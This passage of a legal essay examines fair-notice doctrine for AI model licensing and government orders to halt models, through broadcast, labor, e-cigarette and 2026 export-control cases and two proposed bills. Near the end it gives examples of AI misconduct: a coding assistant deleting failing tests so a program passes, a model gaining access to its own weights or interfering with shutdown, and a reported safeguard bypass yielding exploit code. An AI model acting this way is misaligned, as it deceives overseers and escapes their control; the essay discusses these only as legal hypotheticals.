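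Three programs aired while that guidance was in force. During an awards show that Fox broadcast in 2002, the singer Cher swore in an unscripted speech. During Fox's broadcast of the next year's show, the presenter Nicole Richie swore twice. In February 2003, ABC's police drama *NYPD Blue* showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds, and the side of her breast for a moment, as she prepared to shower.

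The FCC changed its policy in 2004, in a case about a fourth program, an NBC broadcast in which the singer Bono swore once while accepting a Golden Globe award. The agency's enforcement staff saw no violation, but the commissioners overruled them and held that even an isolated use of the word could be indecent. They imposed no penalty for that broadcast, but then applied the new policy to the three earlier programs. They found that Fox had broken the law but did not fine it. In 2008 they fined each of 45 ABC stations $27,500, nearly $1.24 million in total.

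In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the FCC had changed its policy lawfully, because the agency acknowledged the change and gave rational reasons for it, such as the harm that a single swear word might do to a child. The agency did not have to prove that the new policy was better than the old one. But in 2012 the Court set aside the orders against Fox and ABC, without dissent, because the policy in force when the programs aired had not given the networks notice that such brief moments could be indecent. An agency can therefore have good reasons for a new policy and still be unable to punish people for what they did before the change.

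Justice Kennedy wrote that the same would be true of a change "this abrupt on any subject", though he thought the point especially clear for rules that touch on speech. An AI developer could therefore rely on the decision without first persuading a court that releasing a model is speech.

The government argued that ABC had notice because the FCC had written in 1960 that televising nudes "might well raise a serious question" under the indecency law. The Supreme Court considered one ambiguous sentence from 43 years earlier too little to support a fine of more than $1 million. Later decisions also weakened the government's argument. The FCC had cleared full frontal nudity in a broadcast of *Schindler's List*, and in 1999 its staff had described 30 seconds of nude buttocks in another program as "very brief" and not indecent in context. Kennedy acknowledged that a concentration camp scene differs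 from a shower scene, but the FCC still had to show that something had warned ABC and was unable to do so.

A company can use a letter that an agency sent to somebody else to show that the agency once read its rules more leniently, as ABC did with the 1999 letter. Courts are reluctant to let the agency use such a letter to prove notice, as EPA found in the *Rollins* case. A developer facing a fine therefore has reason to look for earlier approvals of models with similar or worse test results.

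### The promise not to penalize Fox

Fox had a harder case than ABC because it had paid no fine. The government conceded that Fox lacked reasonable notice about isolated swear words, but argued that the FCC had imposed no sanction. The agency had also promised not to consider the two broadcasts in renewing Fox's station licenses or in any other context.

The Court held that the promise did not cure the defect. By statute, the FCC may consider "any history of prior offenses" when it sets a fine, so future commissioners could have used the finding to fine Fox more. The agency had also written that it was "not inequitable" to hold Fox responsible for the 2003 show. Kennedy wrote that due process does not leave companies at the mercy of "noblesse oblige", meaning the good will of officials.

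The finding also harmed Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers, who read about such findings in the newspapers. In its permanent record, the FCC described Richie's remarks as vulgar and shocking and faulted Fox for failing to protect children from them. The justices counted this harm together with the risk of higher fines, and did not hold that reputational harm alone would have been enough.

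An AI agency might make a similar promise, declaring that last year's release violated the law under the five-attempt test but waiving the fine because it only wants to educate the industry. Where a first violation raises the maximum fine for the next one, as it will under New York's new AI article, the finding would still have the same legal effect as the one against Fox. Customers might also leave a company that the government had found to have released a dangerous model. The agency could avoid both harms by stating that the model met the criteria in force at the time and that the new test applies from a given date.

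A lower court had struck down the whole indecency policy as too vague, but the justices vacated that ruling and decided only that Fox and ABC lacked notice when their programs aired. They did not decide whether the policy restricted too much speech, or whether the 2004 version was clear enough to enforce against later broadcasts. The FCC remained free to revise it again. *Supreme Court Issues Narrow Decision in Favor of Broadcasters on Broadcast Indecency* (2012) calls the outcome a narrow victory. A developer that won on the same ground would avoid the penalty but still not know whether the agency's current criteria were lawful.

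### Decades without enforcement

An agency can also surprise an industry without contradicting anything it has published, by acting against a practice it has long tolerated. Drug companies employ detailers, who visit doctors to persuade them to prescribe particular medicines. Employers must pay overtime to most workers but not to "outside salesmen", and for decades drug companies treated detailers as salesmen and the Labor Department never objected. Then two detailers sued SmithKline Beecham for overtime, and the department supported their view of the law. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *High Court Accords No Deference to Department of Labor's Regulatory Interpretation* (2012), the department first announced this reading in a 2009 brief, and it would have affected more than 90,000 detailers.

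In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to give this reading the usual deference because it would have exposed the company to potentially massive liability for conduct well before the announcement. The justices called this "unfair surprise", and they thought the only plausible explanation for the department's long inaction was that it had accepted the practice. Gibson Dunn (2012) quotes their warning that the danger is "acute" after "a very lengthy period of conspicuous inaction".

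After declining to defer to the department, the Court interpreted the regulations itself and decided, five to four, that detailers are outside salesmen, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* reports. SmithKline therefore won because the department was wrong about the law, not because the company lacked notice. The case supports a developer's claim of surprise but does not establish that an agency's long silence bars a penalty when its reading is correct.

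AI developers will also have trouble matching the facts of *Christopher*. AI licensing agencies will be too new to have decades of inaction behind them, and an agency does not accept a practice merely by not having dealt with it yet. A developer would have a better argument if it had sent the agency single-attempt results with three successive applications and officials had approved each one without comment. The agency would then have known about the practice, as the Labor Department did in *Christopher*, where that knowledge made its inaction conspicuous.

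### E-cigarettes and the protection of public health

The closest modern parallel to an AI licensing dispute is the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). A 2009 law bars companies from selling a new tobacco product unless they convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must weigh the chance that smokers will quit against the chance that other people will start. In 2016 the FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes, which were already widely sold. It delayed enforcement to give companies time to apply, and a court later set a deadline of September 9, 2020. More than 500 companies submitted applications for over 6.5 million products.

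AI licensing could easily begin the same way, with a broad standard, a popular product already on the market, unsettled science, and an agency that has to work out its criteria while applications accumulate.

The FDA published a great deal of advice before the deadline. At a public meeting in 2018, it presented slides stating that an application would need "no specific studies". In its 2019 guidance, it did not expect long-term studies and let applicants rely on reviews of published research, though it described these as a "less robust form of support". It recommended comparisons with other tobacco products and left applicants some choice about which ones. It also urged companies to submit marketing plans explaining how they would keep their products away from children, and in a proposed rule it called the information in those plans "critical".

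Triton and Vapetasia, two makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids, applied on the last day. Both submitted a review of the scientific literature, and Vapetasia added a survey in which 83 percent of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them stop smoking.

In July 2021, while these applications were pending, an internal FDA memo called the lack of a randomized trial or a study following the same users over time a "fatal flaw". A second memo in August allowed for other strong evidence, but the agency withdrew it eight days later. The FDA then rejected both companies' applications because it found no reliable evidence that their sweet flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored products did. The sweet flavors needed that added benefit to make up for their greater appeal to children. The agency did not read the companies' marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency".

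The full Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies in 2024 and accused the FDA of pulling a "regulatory switcheroo", as quoted by Howe in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*.

### Why the Court found no change of position

The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously on most points. Justice Alito explained that a court first decides whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the agency must show that it knew it was changing course and had good reasons, and it must consider serious reliance on the old policy.

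Triton and Vapetasia mostly failed to show that the FDA had changed its requirements. The FDA had never promised to accept a particular kind of evidence. It had told companies they could skip clinical trials if they offered other rigorous evidence, and it found that these two had not. Their own literature review concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether flavors helped people quit, and Vapetasia had not tied its survey to its own flavors. The FDA said it had not relied on the "fatal flaw" memo, and the justices accepted this because the companies had no strong evidence of bad faith.

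The comparison with tobacco-flavored products was a closer question. The FDA could not point to any document in which it had explicitly asked for that comparison. But it had asked for comparisons and had warned that young people preferred fruit and candy flavors, so Alito called the requirement a "natural consequence" of its guidance. He also noted that the companies had tried to compare flavors in their applications, which suggested that they understood what the FDA wanted.

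The companies' third complaint was that the FDA had earlier concentrated on cartridge-based devices, which they did not make. The Supreme Court replied that the agency had only stated its enforcement priorities and had never promised to leave other devices alone. Even if this was a change, the agency had good reason for it, because surveys showed that young people who lost access to flavored cartridges moved to flavored disposable e-cigarettes. The FDA could infer that they would also move to refillable ones, although it had no data showing this.

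Alito criticized the FDA's communication, describing an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance" that was "unable or unwilling" to tell applicants clearly what they had to provide. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to disagree with that description. In her view, the FDA had sensibly left companies free to choose their evidence, and nobody should have been surprised that it demanded rigorous proof for a product that attracts children.

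Sotomayor had a point, because flexible guidance can help applicants. If an AI agency accepted only one kind of laboratory trial, developers could not use a cheaper method that worked as well. But the Court's approach rewards an agency for committing to nothing, since an agency cannot contradict a position it never took. Under *Wages*, Triton and Vapetasia would have had a stronger case if the FDA had given clearer instructions and then departed from them.

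The decision also means that an applicant cannot expect an agency to freeze its criteria on the filing date. The companies filed in September 2020, and the FDA was still working out how to judge their evidence the next summer. An applicant can object if the agency contradicts its earlier guidance without explanation or, under a Fifth Circuit precedent, uses an individual case to announce something so new that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

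### What the Court did not decide

The Fifth Circuit had also faulted the FDA for failing to give fair notice. Alito saw little difference between that complaint, as the companies presented it, and a complaint about a change of position, so he analyzed them together. The companies also seemed to argue that the FDA had violated due process simply by putting them out of business without clear notice. The justices did not decide that question, because it was outside the issue they had agreed to hear and the companies had barely developed it. Nor did they decide whether the statute was unconstitutionally vague, an argument that only outside groups had raised.

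*Wages* therefore does not establish that license applicants have no right to fair notice, or that the change-in-position doctrine covers informal guidance. The Court had usually applied the doctrine to more formal agency positions, and its only reason for assuming that guidance counted was that neither side disputed the point. An AI agency that explained its criteria only in guidance could still argue that the doctrine does not cover them.

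The FDA did not contest the finding that it had wrongly changed its position on marketing plans, but argued that the error was harmless because it had since read similar plans from other companies and rejected those applications too. The Fifth Circuit had treated an error as harmless only if the law required the agency to reach the same result. The justices considered that test too strict, but they also doubted the FDA's more lenient one and sent the question back. Mealey's *E-Liquid Companies Prepare New FDA Challenge After Partial High Court Loss* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the two companies asked the full Fifth Circuit to consider that question, along with a claim that the FDA should have followed formal rulemaking procedures.

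An AI developer could be in a similar position if an agency called its plan for monitoring users "critical" and then refused a license without reading it. That would be a much stronger claim than a complaint about vague advice on evidence, but winning it might not get the product licensed. The FDA later began to read every applicant's plan. It found nothing new in the plan from another company, VDX Distro, and refused permission again. It told VDX that only locks on the device, such as a fingerprint reader, had so far provided enough protection.

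### The Fifth Circuit's decisions in 2026

VDX argued that "appropriate for the protection of the public health" was too vague. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in June 2026 (opinion reprinted in Law.co's *VDX Distro v. FDA*, 2026). The judges reasoned that the phrase only guides the FDA in deciding which companies may sell e-cigarettes and does not prohibit anything. The law's actual prohibition, on selling e-cigarettes without permission, is clear. A company that the FDA turns down has not broken any law and owes no penalty.

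This strongly supports an AI agency that refuses licenses under an "unreasonable risk" standard. The same reasoning would not have protected the release bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which used that phrase to define what a developer must not do. It is also incomplete, because the opinion does not discuss the danger of arbitrary enforcement, which exists even if no applicant has done anything wrong.

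In August a different Fifth Circuit panel ruled against the FDA in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). The panel accepted that *Wages* defeated most complaints about a change of position. But the FDA had required the comparison with tobacco-flavored products in more than a million denials, and had in effect instructed staff in internal memos to apply it every time. The panel concluded that the FDA had made a binding rule. Federal law generally requires an agency to propose such a rule publicly and consider comments before adopting it, and the FDA had not done so. The panel cancelled the denials and sent the applications back to the agency.

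An agency may revise its interpretation of an existing rule without public comment, the Supreme Court explained in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), which concerned the Labor Department's repeated reversals on overtime for mortgage-loan officers. But it is hard to tell an interpretation from a new requirement. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) reports that, nine days before *NicQuid*, the Ninth Circuit decided that the same FDA standard was not the kind of rule that needs comment. The post also predicts that the FDA will appeal its Fifth Circuit loss.

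The disagreement matters to AI developers because many have their headquarters in California, where Ninth Circuit law applies. They might not have to sue there. NicQuid is based outside the Fifth Circuit's territory but was able to use that court because a Texas retailer joined its case. If an AI licensing law had similar provisions on where to sue, a developer could look for a Texas customer to join its case.

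### A model that fails this year's test at renewal

For the developer in the opening example, a refusal to renew would resemble *Wages* more than *Fox*, because the agency would be judging present risk instead of past conduct. The developer would first have to show that the agency changed its position, which depends on how firmly the agency had committed to the single-attempt test.

| What last year's guidance stated | Refusing renewal under the five-attempt test | Fining the developer for last year's release |
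|---|---|---|
| The agency will allow one attempt at each task | A change, which the agency must acknowledge and justify | *Fox* bars the fine |
| The agency will allow one attempt until it announces a new test | A change, but the developer's reliance is weak because it had a warning | *Fox* bars the fine |
| Testing may include repeated attempts | Probably no change | Doubtful, because the developer did not know how many attempts or how the agency would count them |
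| The agency will use appropriate tests | No change | Doubtful, unless a careful developer would have expected repeated attempts |

If the guidance did promise a single attempt, the agency could still justify the change fairly easily. Evidence that users get around safeguards by asking repeatedly would be a good reason. That evidence could come from other companies' models, since the FDA was allowed to reason from one kind of e-cigarette to another. But the agency would have to say openly that it was replacing the old test, and could not describe the new one as what it had always required.

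Reliance is a weaker argument than developers might hope. *Wages* contrasted the e-cigarette makers with the employers in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), whose industry had relied on a Labor Department policy for decades. A developer with a one-year license can point only to a year of investment and the businesses that built products on its model. The agency would still have to address those facts, because *Encino*, in a passage quoted in 717 Madison Place's *Supreme Court Case of the Week*, requires a reasoned explanation when an agency disregards circumstances that its old policy produced. A sensible agency might give hospitals or banks that use the model several months to switch, or explain why the danger is too urgent to allow a delay.

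A developer that won on this ground would usually get a new decision rather than a license. The agency could acknowledge the change, explain it properly, and refuse again. The developer may gain more from the delay, since section 558(c) would normally keep its license in force in the meantime. It could use those months to add a safeguard that limits repeated attempts and then ask for another test. In *NicQuid*, the Fifth Circuit criticized the FDA for giving manufacturers no chance to fix their applications after it settled on its standard.

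The developer might have two other arguments. If the agency applied the five-attempt test to every model without exception and had never invited public comment on it, *NicQuid* would support a challenge in the Fifth Circuit. If the agency refused renewal only because of the failed test, the developer could invoke *Chrysler*, although that would not help much if the agency had announced the test well before the renewal.

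### A fine for last year's release

A fine would raise the same fair notice problem as in *Fox*. If the guidance promised a single attempt and the model passed, the agency could not punish the release because of a test it adopted later, even if it showed that the new test was better or that the model had been dangerous all along. In *Fox*, the FCC could not fine ABC under its new policy, although it had given good reasons for the policy.

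Vague guidance helps the agency at renewal but hurts it in a penalty case. At renewal, an agency that promised only "appropriate tests" can answer that it has not changed anything. In a penalty case, it has to show that the developer could have found out what the law required, which EPA failed to show in *General Electric*, and a vague promise is poor evidence of that. The government might argue that the five-attempt test was a "natural consequence" of its guidance, but Alito used that phrase to decide whether the FDA had changed its position, and he left open what notice the Constitution requires.

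Unlike a broadcast, an AI model may run on a company's servers for years. Once the agency announces the new test, a developer that keeps offering the model has notice of it, so *Fox* does not protect what the developer does from then on. The agency would still have to address the existing license before treating continued service as a violation, and it should allow time for retesting. But a developer that published its model's weights under the old criteria cannot take the copies back, so fining it for failing to withdraw them would in effect punish it for the original release.

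A company facing a penalty may also be entitled to a jury trial. The Fifth Circuit (2026) cancelled a $19,192 penalty against a shop accused of selling unauthorized vapes because the government had imposed it without one. A company that is only refused a license gets no jury trial on whether its product is safe enough.

Developers should be more careful about relying on an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance* reports on a suit over a new FDA policy that lets e-cigarettes onto the market without the review the statute requires. A company that starts selling under that policy depends on officials choosing not to enforce the statute, and *Wages* held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. If an AI agency let developers release unlicensed models while it worked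 through a backlog, it could end that arrangement with little explanation. A developer fined for a release during the grace period would cite *Fox*, but would have a weaker claim of surprise than ABC did, because the statute had required a license all along.

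## Direct orders and unpublished standards in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government forced one developer to withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold back a third model. No statute required a license to release an AI model, and the government had published no standard that any of the three models failed. It acted through a private letter and an informal request, so a court applying the notice rules would have had no license condition to interpret.

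### A voluntary testing program

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would designate any model above a certain threshold as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

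The order states that its section on these models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *License to Model* (2026), an overview by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that the administration has stressed that the framework is voluntary.

A developer could learn little from the order about what the government would accept. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order never defines "trusted partner" and sets no time when everyone else may use a designated model. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order does not guarantee that developers will learn the threshold or the test method.

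### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mythos 5 is very good at finding security flaws in software, and Fable 5 is the version Anthropic had released to the public. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license "until further notice" to give any foreign national access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

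Export officials call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter, because it informs one company that it needs a license for something other companies may still do without one. A former State Department legal adviser explains in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but no earlier letter was nearly as broad.

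The government and Anthropic gave different impressions of the danger. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes news reports that a US company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which reportedly let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. It said officials had verbally described one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders could not check either account because the government did not publish its evidence.

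The restrictions ended in stages. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Lutnick wrote on June 26 that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He also noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found no explanation of what that meant. A June 30 letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed the license requirement for both models. Bove (2026) reported on July 1 that Fable 5 was back online worldwide and that Lutnick credited two weeks of work to ensure its "alignment" with US interests.

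### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The administration approved a broad release on July 8.

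The Center for American Progress reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, and that several senators wrote to ask what it contained.

### The government's grounds and its critics

The June 12 letter relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation lets Commerce require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A Commerce spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) described the two weeks as an effort to keep American AI in the lead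 while "safeguarding our security".

The regulation partly fits the facts because foreign spies would want a tool for breaking into computers. But the regulation names particular countries, while the letter covered citizens of every country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

Critics objected mostly to the lack of a standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that Commerce acted before the executive order's testing process could have begun. Neither Anthropic nor the Center for American Progress opposed a power to stop dangerous models. Anthropic wanted a statutory process that was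 "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Some critics also suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the June letter. In February the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the label unconstitutional. But in a related case, a divided D.C. Circuit panel let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute had anything to do with the letter.

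### Notice to the company that receives an order

A direct order gives its recipient clear notice of what to do. After June 12, Anthropic knew that it could not give foreign nationals access to two named models without a license. If Commerce had fined it for doing so anyway, the company could hardly have argued that it did not know what Commerce required. The D.C. Circuit gave a similar example of adequate notice in the GE case, in which EPA tells a company to get a permit.

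Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unlawful. The order treated a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on that classification. A user gets answers but never receives the model's weights or code. Commerce's best reply is that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program is not an export, even though people can work out the source code from that version.

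The letter does not help the government punish conduct that occurred before it arrived. Mayer Brown reports that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on Commerce's website at the end of June. A developer fined for serving foreign users before it received a letter could cite them, much as Trinity cited the FCC's statements about nonprofits.

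The same opinions protect developers that have not received a letter. Anthropic's rivals know about its letter because news organizations published it, but the letter imposed a requirement only on Anthropic. Commerce would have to send the other developers their own letters or change its public position before it could safely fine them.

### Notice to everyone else

The government had published nothing that developers could use to predict which model it would stop next. Anthropic had let US officials and outside groups test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch. It argued that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so an order based on one would halt nearly all new releases if the government treated all developers alike. A developer that wanted to avoid a similar order would not know whether to fix every narrow weakness, build a less capable model, or check first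 whether rival models could already do the same things.

The fair notice rule fits this problem poorly because the order was probably not a sanction. Commerce judged that the models posed a risk, not that Anthropic had broken a rule. That makes the order more like a refusal on the merits, or like a car recall for a safety defect, a type of recall that the court in *Chrysler* left out of its ruling. But when a manufacturer refuses a defect recall ordered by NHTSA, the agency has to prove the danger in court, with evidence the manufacturer can challenge.

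Arbitrary enforcement is the more serious concern. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the government stopped one company's product and left a competitor's comparable product on sale. Officials may have had a good reason, such as a more serious bypass that they did not want to describe in public. But without a stated standard for judging the two decisions, nobody outside the government could tell a good reason from favoritism.

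The government could have published general criteria for when it would act on a bypass, and doing so would not have helped attackers. For example, it could have announced that it would act only when a bypass unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities that other public models lack. Keeping a new bypass itself secret is easy to defend, since publishing it would help attackers, and the government could not have written a rule in advance about a technique nobody had discovered.

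If a developer learned the executive order's classified threshold, it still could not tell whether its competitors faced the same one. A confidential test protocol has the same drawback.

### Which legal limits reach export decisions

The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, licensing and judicial review. A developer therefore cannot rely on section 558(c) for a warning letter, or on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *NicQuid* for a chance to comment. It also cannot bring an ordinary claim that Commerce changed its position without explanation, although the advisory opinions on remote access would make that claim strong against most other agencies.

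The export statute still requires notice and a hearing before Commerce imposes a civil penalty. Section 552 of Title 5 also still applies, because the exemption does not cover it. That section generally bars an agency from using a rule against someone if the agency should have published the rule and did not, unless the person actually knew its terms. It would help a developer penalized under an unpublished general policy, but it does not apply to properly classified material, which may include the NSA's threshold.

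A company can also claim that an agency acted completely outside its statutory powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing maker made this claim after Commerce restricted its access to American goods over alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit accepted that such claims are possible but required an extreme error, in effect a violation of a clear and specific command. An argument that website access is not an "export" might not meet that test, since the statute does not mention AI models. More generally, Cremean (2026) argues in a law review article that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions.

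Due process also applies, in a limited form, to national security decisions. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls Corporation v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to respond. Anthropic could have used *Ralls* to demand the unclassified evidence about the bypass. The government would have replied that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, as the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about tea imports. Anthropic could have answered that the order also destroyed its American business, as officials could have predicted.

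Even if Anthropic had won completely under *Ralls*, it would have learned only the government's case against Anthropic's models. *Ralls* does not require the government to publish a standard that other developers could use.

OpenAI would have had even less to challenge, because it was legally free to refuse the government's request and the executive order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech. To rely on that decision, OpenAI would have had to show that releasing its model was speech and that the request carried a threat.

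The Next Web (2026) reports that one customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued over the letter to Anthropic on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, and it argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which may have ended the case. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the D.C. Circuit dismissed an arms maker's challenge as moot after the State Department stopped refusing its export licenses. Legion could argue that short orders will always end before a court can rule, but it would normally have to show that it was likely to face another one itself.

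### Two bills from July

Two U.S. House bills would give the government express power to stop a model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which would also license assessors, would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce. Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

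| | June 12 letter | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Unacceptable risk" that an item reaches certain military intelligence services | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| Explanation to the developer | Legal provisions, but no details of the concern | The source of the risk, "with reasonable particularity", and written findings for a final order | None required in the bill |
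| How long the order lasts | "Until further notice" | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit |
| When it must end | Not stated | When the developer meets criteria stated in the order, or the imminent risk is gone | Not stated |
| First chance of court review | Only for limited kinds of claim | Usually after a final order | As soon as the order issues |
| Maximum civil penalty for defiance | Set by export law | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

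Both bills penalize a company for defying an order, not for releasing a model that turned out to be dangerous. This avoids most fair notice problems for the company that receives the order. Companies still face uncertainty about when the government may issue an order and about duties they have to work out for themselves.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is years away. A model that might help someone build a weapon in 2031 poses a foreseeable risk today. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make "imminent" almost meaningless, but Congress could remove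 the doubt by requiring that the harm itself be likely within a stated period.

The trigger also leaves out benefits. Even if an assessor certified that a model's benefits outweighed its risks, the Secretary could still stop the model because the risk was present and material.

The bill's safeguards are much stronger than anything Anthropic received in June. Under section 8, the letter would have had to describe the bypass with reasonable particularity, list any corrective action that would solve the problem, and state the criteria for lifting the order. The Secretary must withdraw an order once the developer meets those criteria, so he could not add unstated demands later. But he could write criteria as vague as "adequate safeguards", because the bill does not require them to be measurable.

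If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, he must apply them to the model before he makes the finding that supports a final order. But section 8 does not require him to publish any, and he would have more freedom if he published none. The bill would give better notice if it set a deadline for publishing methods and barred final orders until he had published them, except in a real emergency.

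The Secretary may act more quickly through a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. He must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but he may skip this step if he explains in writing why the danger requires immediate action. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing. At the hearing, the developer can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

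These provisional orders leave the biggest gap in the bill. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can hear only claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional, so a developer that objected only to its own treatment would have to wait. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar provisional order could begin and end without a court examining the evidence. The bill also requires publication only of final orders, renewals and withdrawals. If a provisional order lapsed after 45 days, other developers might never learn why the Secretary had issued it, although Congress would receive a copy within three days.

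An order also covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the outputs of the model it stops. Developers often use one model's answers to train the next, and the bill does not define how large a share is substantial. A developer that guessed wrong could owe $10 million a day, so it would have a reasonable fair-notice argument unless the order specified the share.

Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. That limit might not have prevented the June letter, which relied on the danger of foreign military intelligence and did not mention mass casualties. An official with weak evidence of catastrophe could use export controls instead and avoid the written findings, the hearing and the time limits. To prevent this, the bill would have to cover every federal order that stops a model for safety or security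 reasons, with separate rules for lesser dangers.

### Unintended goals and the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security act only after an incident, which should be easier to prove than a forecast of one. Parts of the definition of an incident are clear. It includes unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, and interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.

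The definition also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill lists serious examples, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but the word "including" before the list means that other cases count too. The definition does not require harm. Suppose a company tells a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests that fail. Nobody intended that goal, so under the literal text Homeland Security could issue an order.

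The phrase "developer or operator" is also unclear, because the bill does not define "operator" and the two may want different things. If a business customer configures a model to pressure people into buying insurance, the customer intends that goal but the developer may not. Similarly, a user who tricks a model into writing attack code intends the result, but the developer does not. The bypass in the June dispute over Fable 5 might therefore have qualified as a loss of control if someone had used it outside a test, even though the model would have been doing what its user asked.

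Homeland Security's order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the department could slow a model down or suspend particular users instead of shutting the model off. The proportionality requirement would probably protect the company with the coding assistant from a shutdown. It would do less to stop officials from choosing which minor incidents to pursue, because nearly every developer would have some.

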